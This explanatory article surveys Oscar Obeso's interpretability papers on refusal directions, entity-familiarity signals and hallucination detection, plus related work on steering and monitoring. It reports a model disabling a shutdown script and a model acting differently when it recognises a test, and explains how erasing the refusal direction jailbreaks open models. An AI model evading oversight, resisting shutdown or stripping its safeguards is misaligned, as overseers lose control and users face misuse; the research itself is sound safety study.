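# Oscar Obeso's research on refusal, knowledge and hallucination in language models

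## What has Oscar Obeso worked on, and what is needed to follow it?

Oscar Obeso, who also publishes as Oscar Balcells Obeso, is a machine-learning researcher from ETH Zürich. Obeso works on interpretability, the study of large language models (the programs behind chat assistants) through the numbers they compute while producing an answer. Since 2024, Obeso has co-written three interpretability papers. They cover why chat models refuse harmful requests, how a model represents whether it has facts about a person or thing, and whether a detector can catch invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised all three.

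The work on refusal began in 2023, when Obeso and Andy Arditi joined SPAR, a programme that gives newcomers to AI safety a mentor. Their mentor was Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky. They hoped to find the "refusal circuit" of Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. A refusal circuit is the set of components that turn a harmful request into a refusal. In an April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team wrote that they had found the rough outlines of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it, so they stopped tracing components and looked for one overall pattern of activity that goes with refusing.

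That search became the first paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024), which reported such a pattern in 13 open chat models. According to the paper's contributions statement, Arditi led the project and the writing, and discovered that erasing the pattern stops refusal. Obeso ran the initial experiments showing that adding a pattern to a model's activity could jailbreak it (get it past its safety training). The two implemented and ran all the experiments in the paper. Panickssery had first proposed looking for a refusal direction, and the other co-authors were Aaquib Syed, Daniel Paleka and Wes Gurnee.

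The second paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, came out in November 2024 and appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals inside models that separate familiar people, films, songs and cities from unfamiliar ones. Javier Ferrando and Obeso contributed equally, and their co-authors were Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

The third paper, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), describes detectors trained to flag invented details token by token. It came out in September 2025 and was revised in February 2026. Obeso and Arditi were co-first authors and partly swapped their earlier roles. Obeso led the project, built the datasets and ran most of the experiments, while Arditi led the writing. The other authors were Ferrando, Joshua Freeman, Cameron Holmes and Nanda.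 A notice for an Argentine online seminar on the paper (Martinez Suñé, 2025, *Recordatorio*) introduced Obeso as a master's student at ETH and a scholar at MATS, another mentoring programme for AI safety research. All three papers are joint work and none sets out Obeso's personal views, so the opinions in them belong to the teams.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token over and over. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for it, usually thousands long. This list is the token's activation. A layer does not overwrite the list. It reads it and adds something, in two steps that Arditi and colleagues write roughly like this:

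x′ = x + Attention(x and the tokens before it)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP step (a small network inside the layer) processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

Many researchers suspect that models store properties in this stream as directions. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, and the more of it an activation contains, the more strongly the property is present. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (2, 0), which is the direction along which the two groups differ. Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. For example, if a harmless request for a soup recipe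 is at (1, 1), adding (2, 0) moves it to (3, 1), the average for harmful requests. If the model then refuses the request, the direction evidently has something to do with refusal. Researchers can also erase a direction, which here means setting the first number to zero and leaving the second unchanged. In a real model, a direction involves thousands of numbers instead of just one, but the arithmetic is the same.

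A probe only reads. It is a small classifier that takes an activation and estimates whether some property is present. The simplest one that Obeso and colleagues use is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes any result into the range from 0 to 1. In the toy case, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4, the average harmful request scores about 0.88 and the average harmless one about 0.12. Their probes estimate the chance that a token belongs to an invented detail.

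Differences in means and probes both need someone to decide beforehand what to look for and to collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without that. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions, the a's are their strengths on this token (nearly all of them zero) and b is a constant. If the toy dictionary held (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 2) would be written as 2 × (1, 1), which uses one entry instead of two. Each entry is called a latent. Training penalises both the gap between the original activation and its rewritten version and the number of latents in use. Afterwards, a researcher looks at which texts activate a latent and works out what it might stand for. Ferrando and colleagues found their familiarity signals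 this way, then used them to steer the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the residual stream.

Probing and steering support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a request is in French, and that might have no bearing on whether the model refuses. The April 2024 post describes a real case from earlier work by Zou and others on the model Vicuna 13B. Their directions classified requests as harmful or harmless with high accuracy. Jailbreak suffixes (strings that an attacker appends to a request) barely affected that accuracy but changed how often the model refused.

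To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. A large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output somehow, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten randomly chosen latents as a comparison.

### Knowledge, truth and honesty

Three questions about a model's statement are easy to run together. Does the model know the answer? Is the statement true? Is it honest?

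A model's knowledge is what it can recall, so Ferrando and colleagues tested it by asking for several facts about each entity. They counted the entity as known if the model got at least two right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the cases in between and accepted that lucky guesses would sometimes count as knowledge. Truth depends on the world, so Obeso and colleagues had a second model search the web for evidence of each name, date or citation. Honesty depends on whether a statement matches what the speaker believes, which checking the facts cannot establish.

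The answers can differ. A model trained on old news may name a former mayor as the current one, which is false but honest. A lucky guess is true but isn't knowledge. A model is dishonest if it can recall the right figure but gives a wrong one to please the user.

Hallucination, where a model states false or unsupported content as fact, is harder to classify. One test question in the second paper asks when the player Wilson Brown was born, but no such player exists. If a model supplies a year even though its activations carry a signal that the name is unfamiliar, the year is a hallucination. It would be a lie only if that signal amounted to something like a belief about the model's own ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues note that recognising entities need not imply any other kind of self-knowledge, and may be specific to the way models recall facts.

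### Pragmatic interpretability

All three papers apply fairly simple tools to behaviour that matters to users. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for this approach more generally in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had earlier pursued an ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network completely, like recovering a program's source code from the finished software. Over the preceding year, it had turned to problems that bear more directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well.

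One reason was that models had become more interesting, because they now did things that earlier models hardly did at all, such as noticing that they were being tested. The other was disappointment that complete reverse-engineering still looked far off and that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complex environments.

SAEs were a large part of the disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they could turn any activation into something readable. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations and how few latents it needed, but later concluded that nobody could tell how much a given improvement on that measure mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and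 this turned out to be mostly false. SAEs remained good at finding things that nobody was looking for, and Google DeepMind cites the familiarity signals from Ferrando and Obeso's project as an example. The team now thinks that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. Obeso had already made this shift in his own papers, from SAEs in 2024 to labelled data and probes in 2025.

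The proxy task replaces the old yardstick. It is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a "North Star", the goal that really matters. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about how close that goal is. The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's group subtracted a direction representing "this is an evaluation", the rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress the effect in a model that already shows it.

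The team also favors simple baselines in the rest of the post, and recommends trying prompts, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in one experiment, the researchers read its reasoning, which showed confusion about which of two instructions took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model complied every time.

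If one direction controls refusal, as proposed in one of Obeso's papers, then erasing it should jailbreak a model, which anyone can check. In another, the entity project, the researchers came across the signals while exploring, before they had a proxy task. They then tested whether steering with the signals changed when a model answers and when it declines. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this project mattered more as evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery than for what it revealed about hallucination.

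The main worry, which the team also raises, is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception altogether. The team's answer is that researchers should keep attacking their own proxies, test them on different data, and adjust or drop any that no longer track the North Star. That is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing when a proxy has drifted, and the team offers no test for that.

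A commenter on the post gave the example of forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". This can draw out hidden information today, but the commenter thought smarter models would probably recognise the trick, so good results now could be misleading. The commenter preferred to build artificial test models that already recognise it. Someone defending the post's position replied that a real model that shows the behaviour is preferable where one exists, because nobody knows how far lessons from artificial models apply to real ones.

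Another commenter objected to planning for impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Google DeepMind leaves room for curiosity, but it wants researchers to set a time limit on open exploration (it aims for two weeks itself) and then look for a proxy task. It also concedes that Lindsey's group, which it admires, finds proxy tasks useful mainly as a final check. It attributes the group's success partly to good taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

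The refusal paper gives some support to both camps. In a later comment under the April 2024 post, Nanda recalled that the project set out to understand a circuit, and that the jailbreak was a fallback idea Arditi came up with from partial results. Nanda had not thought the paper a big deal, because it was already standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, but now takes from it the lesson that a compelling application matters a great deal. Nanda wrote of the change of approach, "I don't think this was a big influence on my shift", though the paper "definitely aligns with that".

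## What makes a chat model refuse a harmful request?

In 2023, Obeso and Arditi first searched the components of Llama-2 7B Chat for the cause of refusal. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests from one template, "Tell me how to make a" plus an object such as a bomb or a pie, so the two sets differed in little but the object. They measured refusal by how much more likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sorry" than with "Sure". Then they saved the model's activations on a harmful request and copied some of them into a run on a harmless one. If the model then refused to explain how to make a pie, the copied activations were enough to cause refusal.

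Copying the activation of one token, from the fixed text that follows the user's message, was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". The model still identified the request as being about pies, but treated them as dangerous. The team took this as evidence that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful.

Most of the effect came from six attention heads, small units inside the attention step that carry information from one token to another. When the team copied only the outputs of those six heads, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. When the team doubled the strength of those outputs, the model refused outright, and in one case described a teddy bear as a living being.

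The six heads were enough to induce refusal but not necessary for it. Arditi reported in a comment that switching them off on harmful requests, or replacing their outputs with those from harmless requests, made no difference, and the model still refused strongly. Other routes through the network must therefore also lead to refusal.

Listing a model's components is not much help if many of them can do the same job. But if they all write a similar signal into the residual stream, researchers can look for that signal without tracing each component. The 2024 paper was a bet that they do. A footnote to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* gives another reason why tracing circuits may have been unpromising. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to shift activations toward certain regions more than it builds new circuits, and the team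 thought that refusal developed only in fine-tuning.

### Finding the direction

The method is the difference in means. For a given layer and token position, the team averaged the model's activations over 128 harmful training prompts and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones:

r = (1/128) Σ h(harmful prompt) − (1/128) Σ h(harmless prompt)

Here h is the activation at a token after the end of the user's request, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. Each layer and position gives one candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of prompts. They did this for 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

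In the two-number example used earlier, harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so r is (2, 0). A new prompt's score is the length of its activation along r:

score = (h · r) / |r|

A prompt at (2.8, 4) scores (2.8 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 2.8, close to the harmful average of 3. A prompt at (0.9, 4) scores 0.9 and looks harmless. The second number doesn't affect the score, so it could represent something else, such as the topic. Adding r to the prompt at (0.9, 4) moves it to (2.9, 4), where it looks harmful but is still about the same topic, as in the pie example.

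According to Arditi, most harmless prompts scored about zero in the real models, and harmful ones scored well above zero. Arditi roughly pictures refusal as more like a switch than like properties that come in degrees, such as how positive a text is. Obeso wrote the part of the April 2024 post that plotted the activations. In the plots, harmful and harmless prompts separated along the axis on which the activations varied most. After a certain layer, this axis matched the difference in means.

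Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning because, it said, people can use the field for malicious purposes. When the team asked why gamification matters in education, the model called gamification harmful. The team was not surprised that adding the direction caused refusals, since earlier work had used a harmfulness direction to raise Vicuna 13B's refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, which showed how fragile the safeguards of open models are.

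Suppression barely changed scores on most general benchmarks, but the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that some TruthfulQA categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Suppression might well change how a model answers those questions.

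Another possible explanation is that an average over 128 prompts picks up other differences between the two sets. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the averaging with an automated search for a direction that controls refusal while changing answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. In seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, suppressing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. With their own direction, the loss was about 40% smaller on average, so a good part of the drop probably came from an imprecise direction. The rest may come from the overlap with refusal that Arditi and colleagues described, but neither team isolated that cause.

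### One direction or many?

The 2024 experiments show that each of the 13 models has a direction that controls refusal, but not whether there are others or what the direction represents. The team called it the refusal direction for convenience, and acknowledged that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something that no person could interpret.

On the number of directions, the later evidence is fairly clear. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole regions of activation space in which any direction controls refusal. The regions are cones. A two-dimensional cone contains every mixture

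r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0 and not both 0

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone holds every arrow that points up, right or anywhere in between. The researchers ruled out negative amounts because these could work against refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models seemed to support larger cones, possibly because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the smallest) and have room for more perpendicular directions.

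The directions in a cone could still all act on one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other, because a change along one can become a change along the other as it passes through the model's layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, so they set a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if suppressing either one leaves the other equally strong at every layer. Several directions came close to passing and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. Intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms.

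Every search used the same sample answers and refusals as targets, which the researchers had generated with the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. It also makes their directions less independent of the 2024 result than they might look.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what the direction represents by comparing the model's internal states at two points. The first was the last token of the user's request, and the second was the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text that follows the request. They focused on harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused, because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide in these cases. The accepted harmful requests resembled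 other harmful requests at the first point and accepted requests at the second. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first point and refused requests at the second.

So the model seems to encode harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later. The team admits that the clusters alone can't establish this, because the model might have misjudged the harm in the cases it got wrong. The team therefore took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Adding either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request, so the team needed a test in which the two would have different effects.

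In the test, the model is told to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so the word that sounds like a refusal means that the request is safe. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user wants to make a cake and the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When the user wants to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It seems to push the model toward words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

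This largely answers the question that Arditi and colleagues left open, since they also read their direction after the end of the request. The direction probably represents something closer to "decline" than to "danger". The same result also fits what Arditi saw with one type of jailbreak in 2024. The refusal signal stayed strong over the harmful words but was much weaker at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Arditi suggested that a monitor could look for the signal at the earlier tokens.

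Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea to build a detector that reads the model's own harmfulness signal. It performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The gap was widest on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. For Qwen2, the detector caught 75% of them and Llama Guard caught 17.8%, according to the team's post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The harmfulness signal barely changed even after fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests. In *HARC* (2026), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, other researchers extract the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two places and try to couple them, so that a model that recognises harm also refuses.

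### How one control can sit on top of many representations

All of this work deals with refusing harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories. Some were about safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. One consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Refusing for lack of knowledge, the subject of Obeso's second paper, is closely related to some of these categories. They computed a difference in means for each category in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

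The 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B pointed different ways, with most pairs having a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 and a few close to perpendicular. Yet steering with them had much the same effect. At the strength used in the main comparison, each direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

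Some of this similarity comes from steering so strongly that the models refuse nearly everything, which leaves little room for differences to show. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and saw the same trade-off, though the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left refusal at about 50%, where the test had started. Suppressing directions separated the categories better. With the safety direction suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories.

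To see why different directions can have similar steering effects, the team broke them down with sparse autoencoders. They adapted a method from Ferrando and Obeso's paper to find latents that were active far more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small core of latents recurred across the categories. The rest appeared in only one or a few categories and matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

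A toy version with three numbers shows how this can work. Let the first number be the shared core, the second a legal disclaimer and the third a statement of confusion. Refusals of legal advice might then have the direction (1, 1, 0), and refusals of incomplete requests (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

which is in the middle of the range that the team measured. Adding either direction raises the first number by the same amount. If the model refuses whenever this number is high enough, both directions cause refusal equally well, and the other two numbers affect only what the refusal says. A researcher who counts refusals sees one control. A researcher who compares the directions, or reads the replies, sees several.

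On this account, the 2024 paper was right that a single direction can control refusal, since adding it makes a model refuse and suppressing it stops most refusals of harmful requests. But the paper's picture was incomplete, because a model evidently also represents why it is refusing. It is less certain how widely this holds. Joad and colleagues read their latents at the last token before the reply, when the decision may already be made, and they make no claim about much larger models. They also cite 2024 experiments by Connor Kissane and others in which models often refused even before fine-tuning. This counts against the earlier idea that refusal develops only in fine-tuning, and suggests that fine-tuning strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

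### Credit and consequences

The April 2024 post soon led to a dispute over credit. Researchers who had worked on *Representation Engineering*, the 2023 paper with the Vicuna 13B experiments, commented that they had already shown the same thing. They pointed to a demonstration in their code repository that bypassed a model's refusal, and wrote that knowingly omitting such closely related work generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though they accepted that the norms for a blog post are weaker. Arditi replied that the 2023 paper had used a harmfulness direction to strengthen refusal in one model and reported no way to bypass it. The demonstration, which Arditi's team had not known about, covered one prompt on one model.

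Arditi apologised for publishing without a related-work section. The team added one, removed the post's citation instructions, and called the request for a citation "highly reasonable", but still rejected the charge of duplication. The objectors wrote that a fair citation would settle the matter and that Nanda had agreed to provide one. A citation seems about the right remedy. Steering with a harmfulness direction was an established technique, as the post now says, but nobody had reported a consistent effect on refusal across so many models.

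Another commenter questioned the choice of topic, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or at most conflicts with its maker's content policy. The team answered that the project mainly tested whether interpretability could achieve something on a real task, and that refusals matter for preventing misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons.

Arditi and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. In a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda called the paper probably one of the most influential Nanda had supervised. Nanda said it had over 400 citations and had inspired at least some research inside every frontier lab. One of Nanda's favourite follow-ups, from Meta, is about guarding models against the technique. Nanda also often meets people who wrongly believe that the paper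 introduced steering vectors.

Nanda has partly changed position on whether publishing was wise. At the time it seemed clearly fine, because anyone who wanted an open model without safeguards could already get one by cheap fine-tuning. "I was wrong on that one", Nanda wrote, "there was real demand". The new method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and other people wrote good tools and tutorials for it. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, came to host about 5,000 models whose names refer to an adaptation of the technique, and three of these had at least 100,000 downloads.

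Nanda still thinks that such models would have been available anyway, and that the paper's effect on research outweighs everything else. That may be true, but the original argument for publishing also depended on an easier method changing little, and the downloads suggest that ease mattered to many people. Nanda had hoped the paper would at least make people more aware of how fragile open models' safeguards are, and thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether anything changed as a result.

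## How does a model register that it does not know something?

A chat model may decline to answer a harmless question about an obscure basketball player because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues call this knowledge refusal. For a model to do this selectively, its activations must differ between names it has facts about and names it doesn't.

To look for that signal, the team took between about 7,500 and 10,900 each of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got none right, then recorded which SAE latents were active on the last token of each name.

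The last token of a name is a sensible place to look because early attention heads gather the parts of the name there. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the last token's activation in the middle layers is enough to recover the whole name if it is frequent in the training data, but not if it is rarer.

### Finding the familiarity latents

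Each latent gets a separation score for each type of entity. For a latent that might signal unfamiliarity, the score is

s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

If a latent activates on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known players, its score for players is the difference, 0.6. For a latent that might signal familiarity, the score is the known share minus the unknown share.

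The team wanted latents that worked for every type, so it ranked them by their lowest score across the four. With invented numbers, the choice between two latents might look like this:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Latent B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Latent B ranks above latent A because it works fairly well in every category, while latent A has a higher average but is useless for songs. The team also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

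The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top "known" latent responds to the film title "12 Angry Men", and the top "unknown" latent responds to "20 Angry Men", a title the model has no facts about. The same two latents separate "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

As a check, the team tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, 53% of the titles activated the unknown latent and 6% activated the known one. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and about 13% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, more titles activated the unknown latent than the known one in all three models. But nearly half did not activate the unknown latent in the Gemma models, so it would be a poor detector of any single unfamiliar song. The team acknowledges that some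 of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

Ferrando and colleagues found, in a large sample of web text, almost no correlation between these latents' activity and the predictability of the token, at most 0.07 in any of the three models. They tested this because famous names are predictable (after "12 Angry", the next word is probably "Men"), so the latents might only track how surprising a token is. The unknown latent did tend to be active on less predictable tokens, but the effect was modest.

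### From an unfamiliar name to a refusal

The team tested whether the latents affect behaviour by asking the chat models 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered the models at the last token of the entity's name and at the template tokens after the question, then counted replies with stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information" as refusals. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of the questions. Adding the unknown latent's direction brought refusals close to 100% for every type of entity, and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known latent's direction lowered refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to answer about without steering.

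The steering was very strong, adding vectors about twice as long as the activation itself. An appendix to the paper shows how Gemma 2 2B's answer changes with steering strength when it is asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, the model answers Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replies that it lacks access to such information. At 500, which is within the team's range, it calls Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 the reply begins with a fragment of a word. The result therefore depends on the comparison with ten random latents, which the team applied at the same layer and strength.

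Erasing a direction avoids this problem because it adds nothing. When the team altered Gemma 2 2B's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown latent's direction, the model refused much less often. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects, and in Llama the known latent did not reduce refusals.

The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had no chat training. Google's chat training included examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. The familiarity latents therefore predate that training, yet they control refusals after it. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This is plausible, since it would take less training than learning to recognise unfamiliar names from scratch. The experiment shows that the chat model responds to the older directions, but it doesn't show whether chat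 training also built other mechanisms.

The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in later layers retrieve attributes from a name. One head retrieves words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" from "Kawhi Leonard", and another retrieves "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown latent's direction to a known name reduced the heads' attention to it, and adding the known latent's direction to an unknown name increased their attention to that name. When the heads attend less to a name, less information about the entity reaches the point where the model writes its answer.

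The team compared these changes with the effects of ten random latents in each model. The known latent raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. The unknown latent lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown latent did much better. Steering with the unknown latent reduces attention and increases refusal, but the team did not test whether the drop in attention causes the increase in refusal.

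The models made less use of the signal when asked directly whether they knew an entity. The team asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question with other entities' names. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it knew nothing about. Adding the unknown latent to known names moved the answer towards "no", and adding the known latent to unknown names pushed it a little further towards "yes".

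### Refusal as the default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a related account of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the model's computation through features, which are similar to SAE latents, and were surprised to find that it declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Names activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen this group. If the name is familiar, "known entity" features inhibit both groups, and the model answers.

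When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because its known-entity features inhibit the default refusal. The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so nothing inhibits the default, and it apologises that it can't find a record of such a person. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-entity features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

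Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default push towards declining is 5, that familiarity subtracts from it, and that the model declines when more than 2 is left:

- Michael Jordan: 5 − 5 = 0, so it answers.
- Michael Batkin: 5 − 0 = 5, so it declines.
- A fairly famous researcher: 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it answers.

The sum contains no term for whether the model has the fact in question. If someone asks for a paper by the fairly famous researcher and the model can't recall one, it will answer anyway with a guess.

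In an Anthropic example consistent with this, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

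This account is broadly compatible with the one from Gemma, with one difference. The unknown latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer about a famous player, but strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic also needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and took this as a sign that it had found only part of the mechanism.

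### Is familiarity self-knowledge?

In the preprint of the entity paper, Ferrando and colleagues suggested that models "might have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they make the stronger claim that the result "shows that models can have self-knowledge". How much this claim means depends on whether the latents represent what a model knows or only which names appeared often in its training data.

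The basic signal also appears in other models and in another language. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models from four families on 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so some of the probe's success may come from differences in spelling.

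In two of the model families, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same names, and the probes kept at least 96% of their AUC. When the English questions also used new names, the probes kept 98 to 100% in Bielik, a Polish family, but only 74 to 93% in Google's Gemma 4. This shows that the signal doesn't depend much on the wording of the question. The names were not translated, so the tests don't cover whether a model recognises a translated name.

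Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B using the difference between its mean activations for well-known and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing the activations for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing those for unfamiliar athletes the other way cut refusals from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. The added vectors were about 0.4 and 0.13 times the length of the activation, respectively. These are far smaller relative to the activation than in the 2024 experiments, although Brzezinka applied them at every token of the answer. Random directions of the same size produced incoherent text and no refusals. This is better evidence that familiarity controls refusal than the very strong steering in Gemma 2, but it comes from one model and 42 athletes per group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it.

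Of the four model families, only Gemma 4 ever declined to answer. The largest model in each of the other three gave 1,600 answers without refusing, even though its activations separated real names from invented ones. Gemma 4 12B refused 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. A familiarity signal evidently leads to refusal only where a model has learned to act on it, which may vary by topic.

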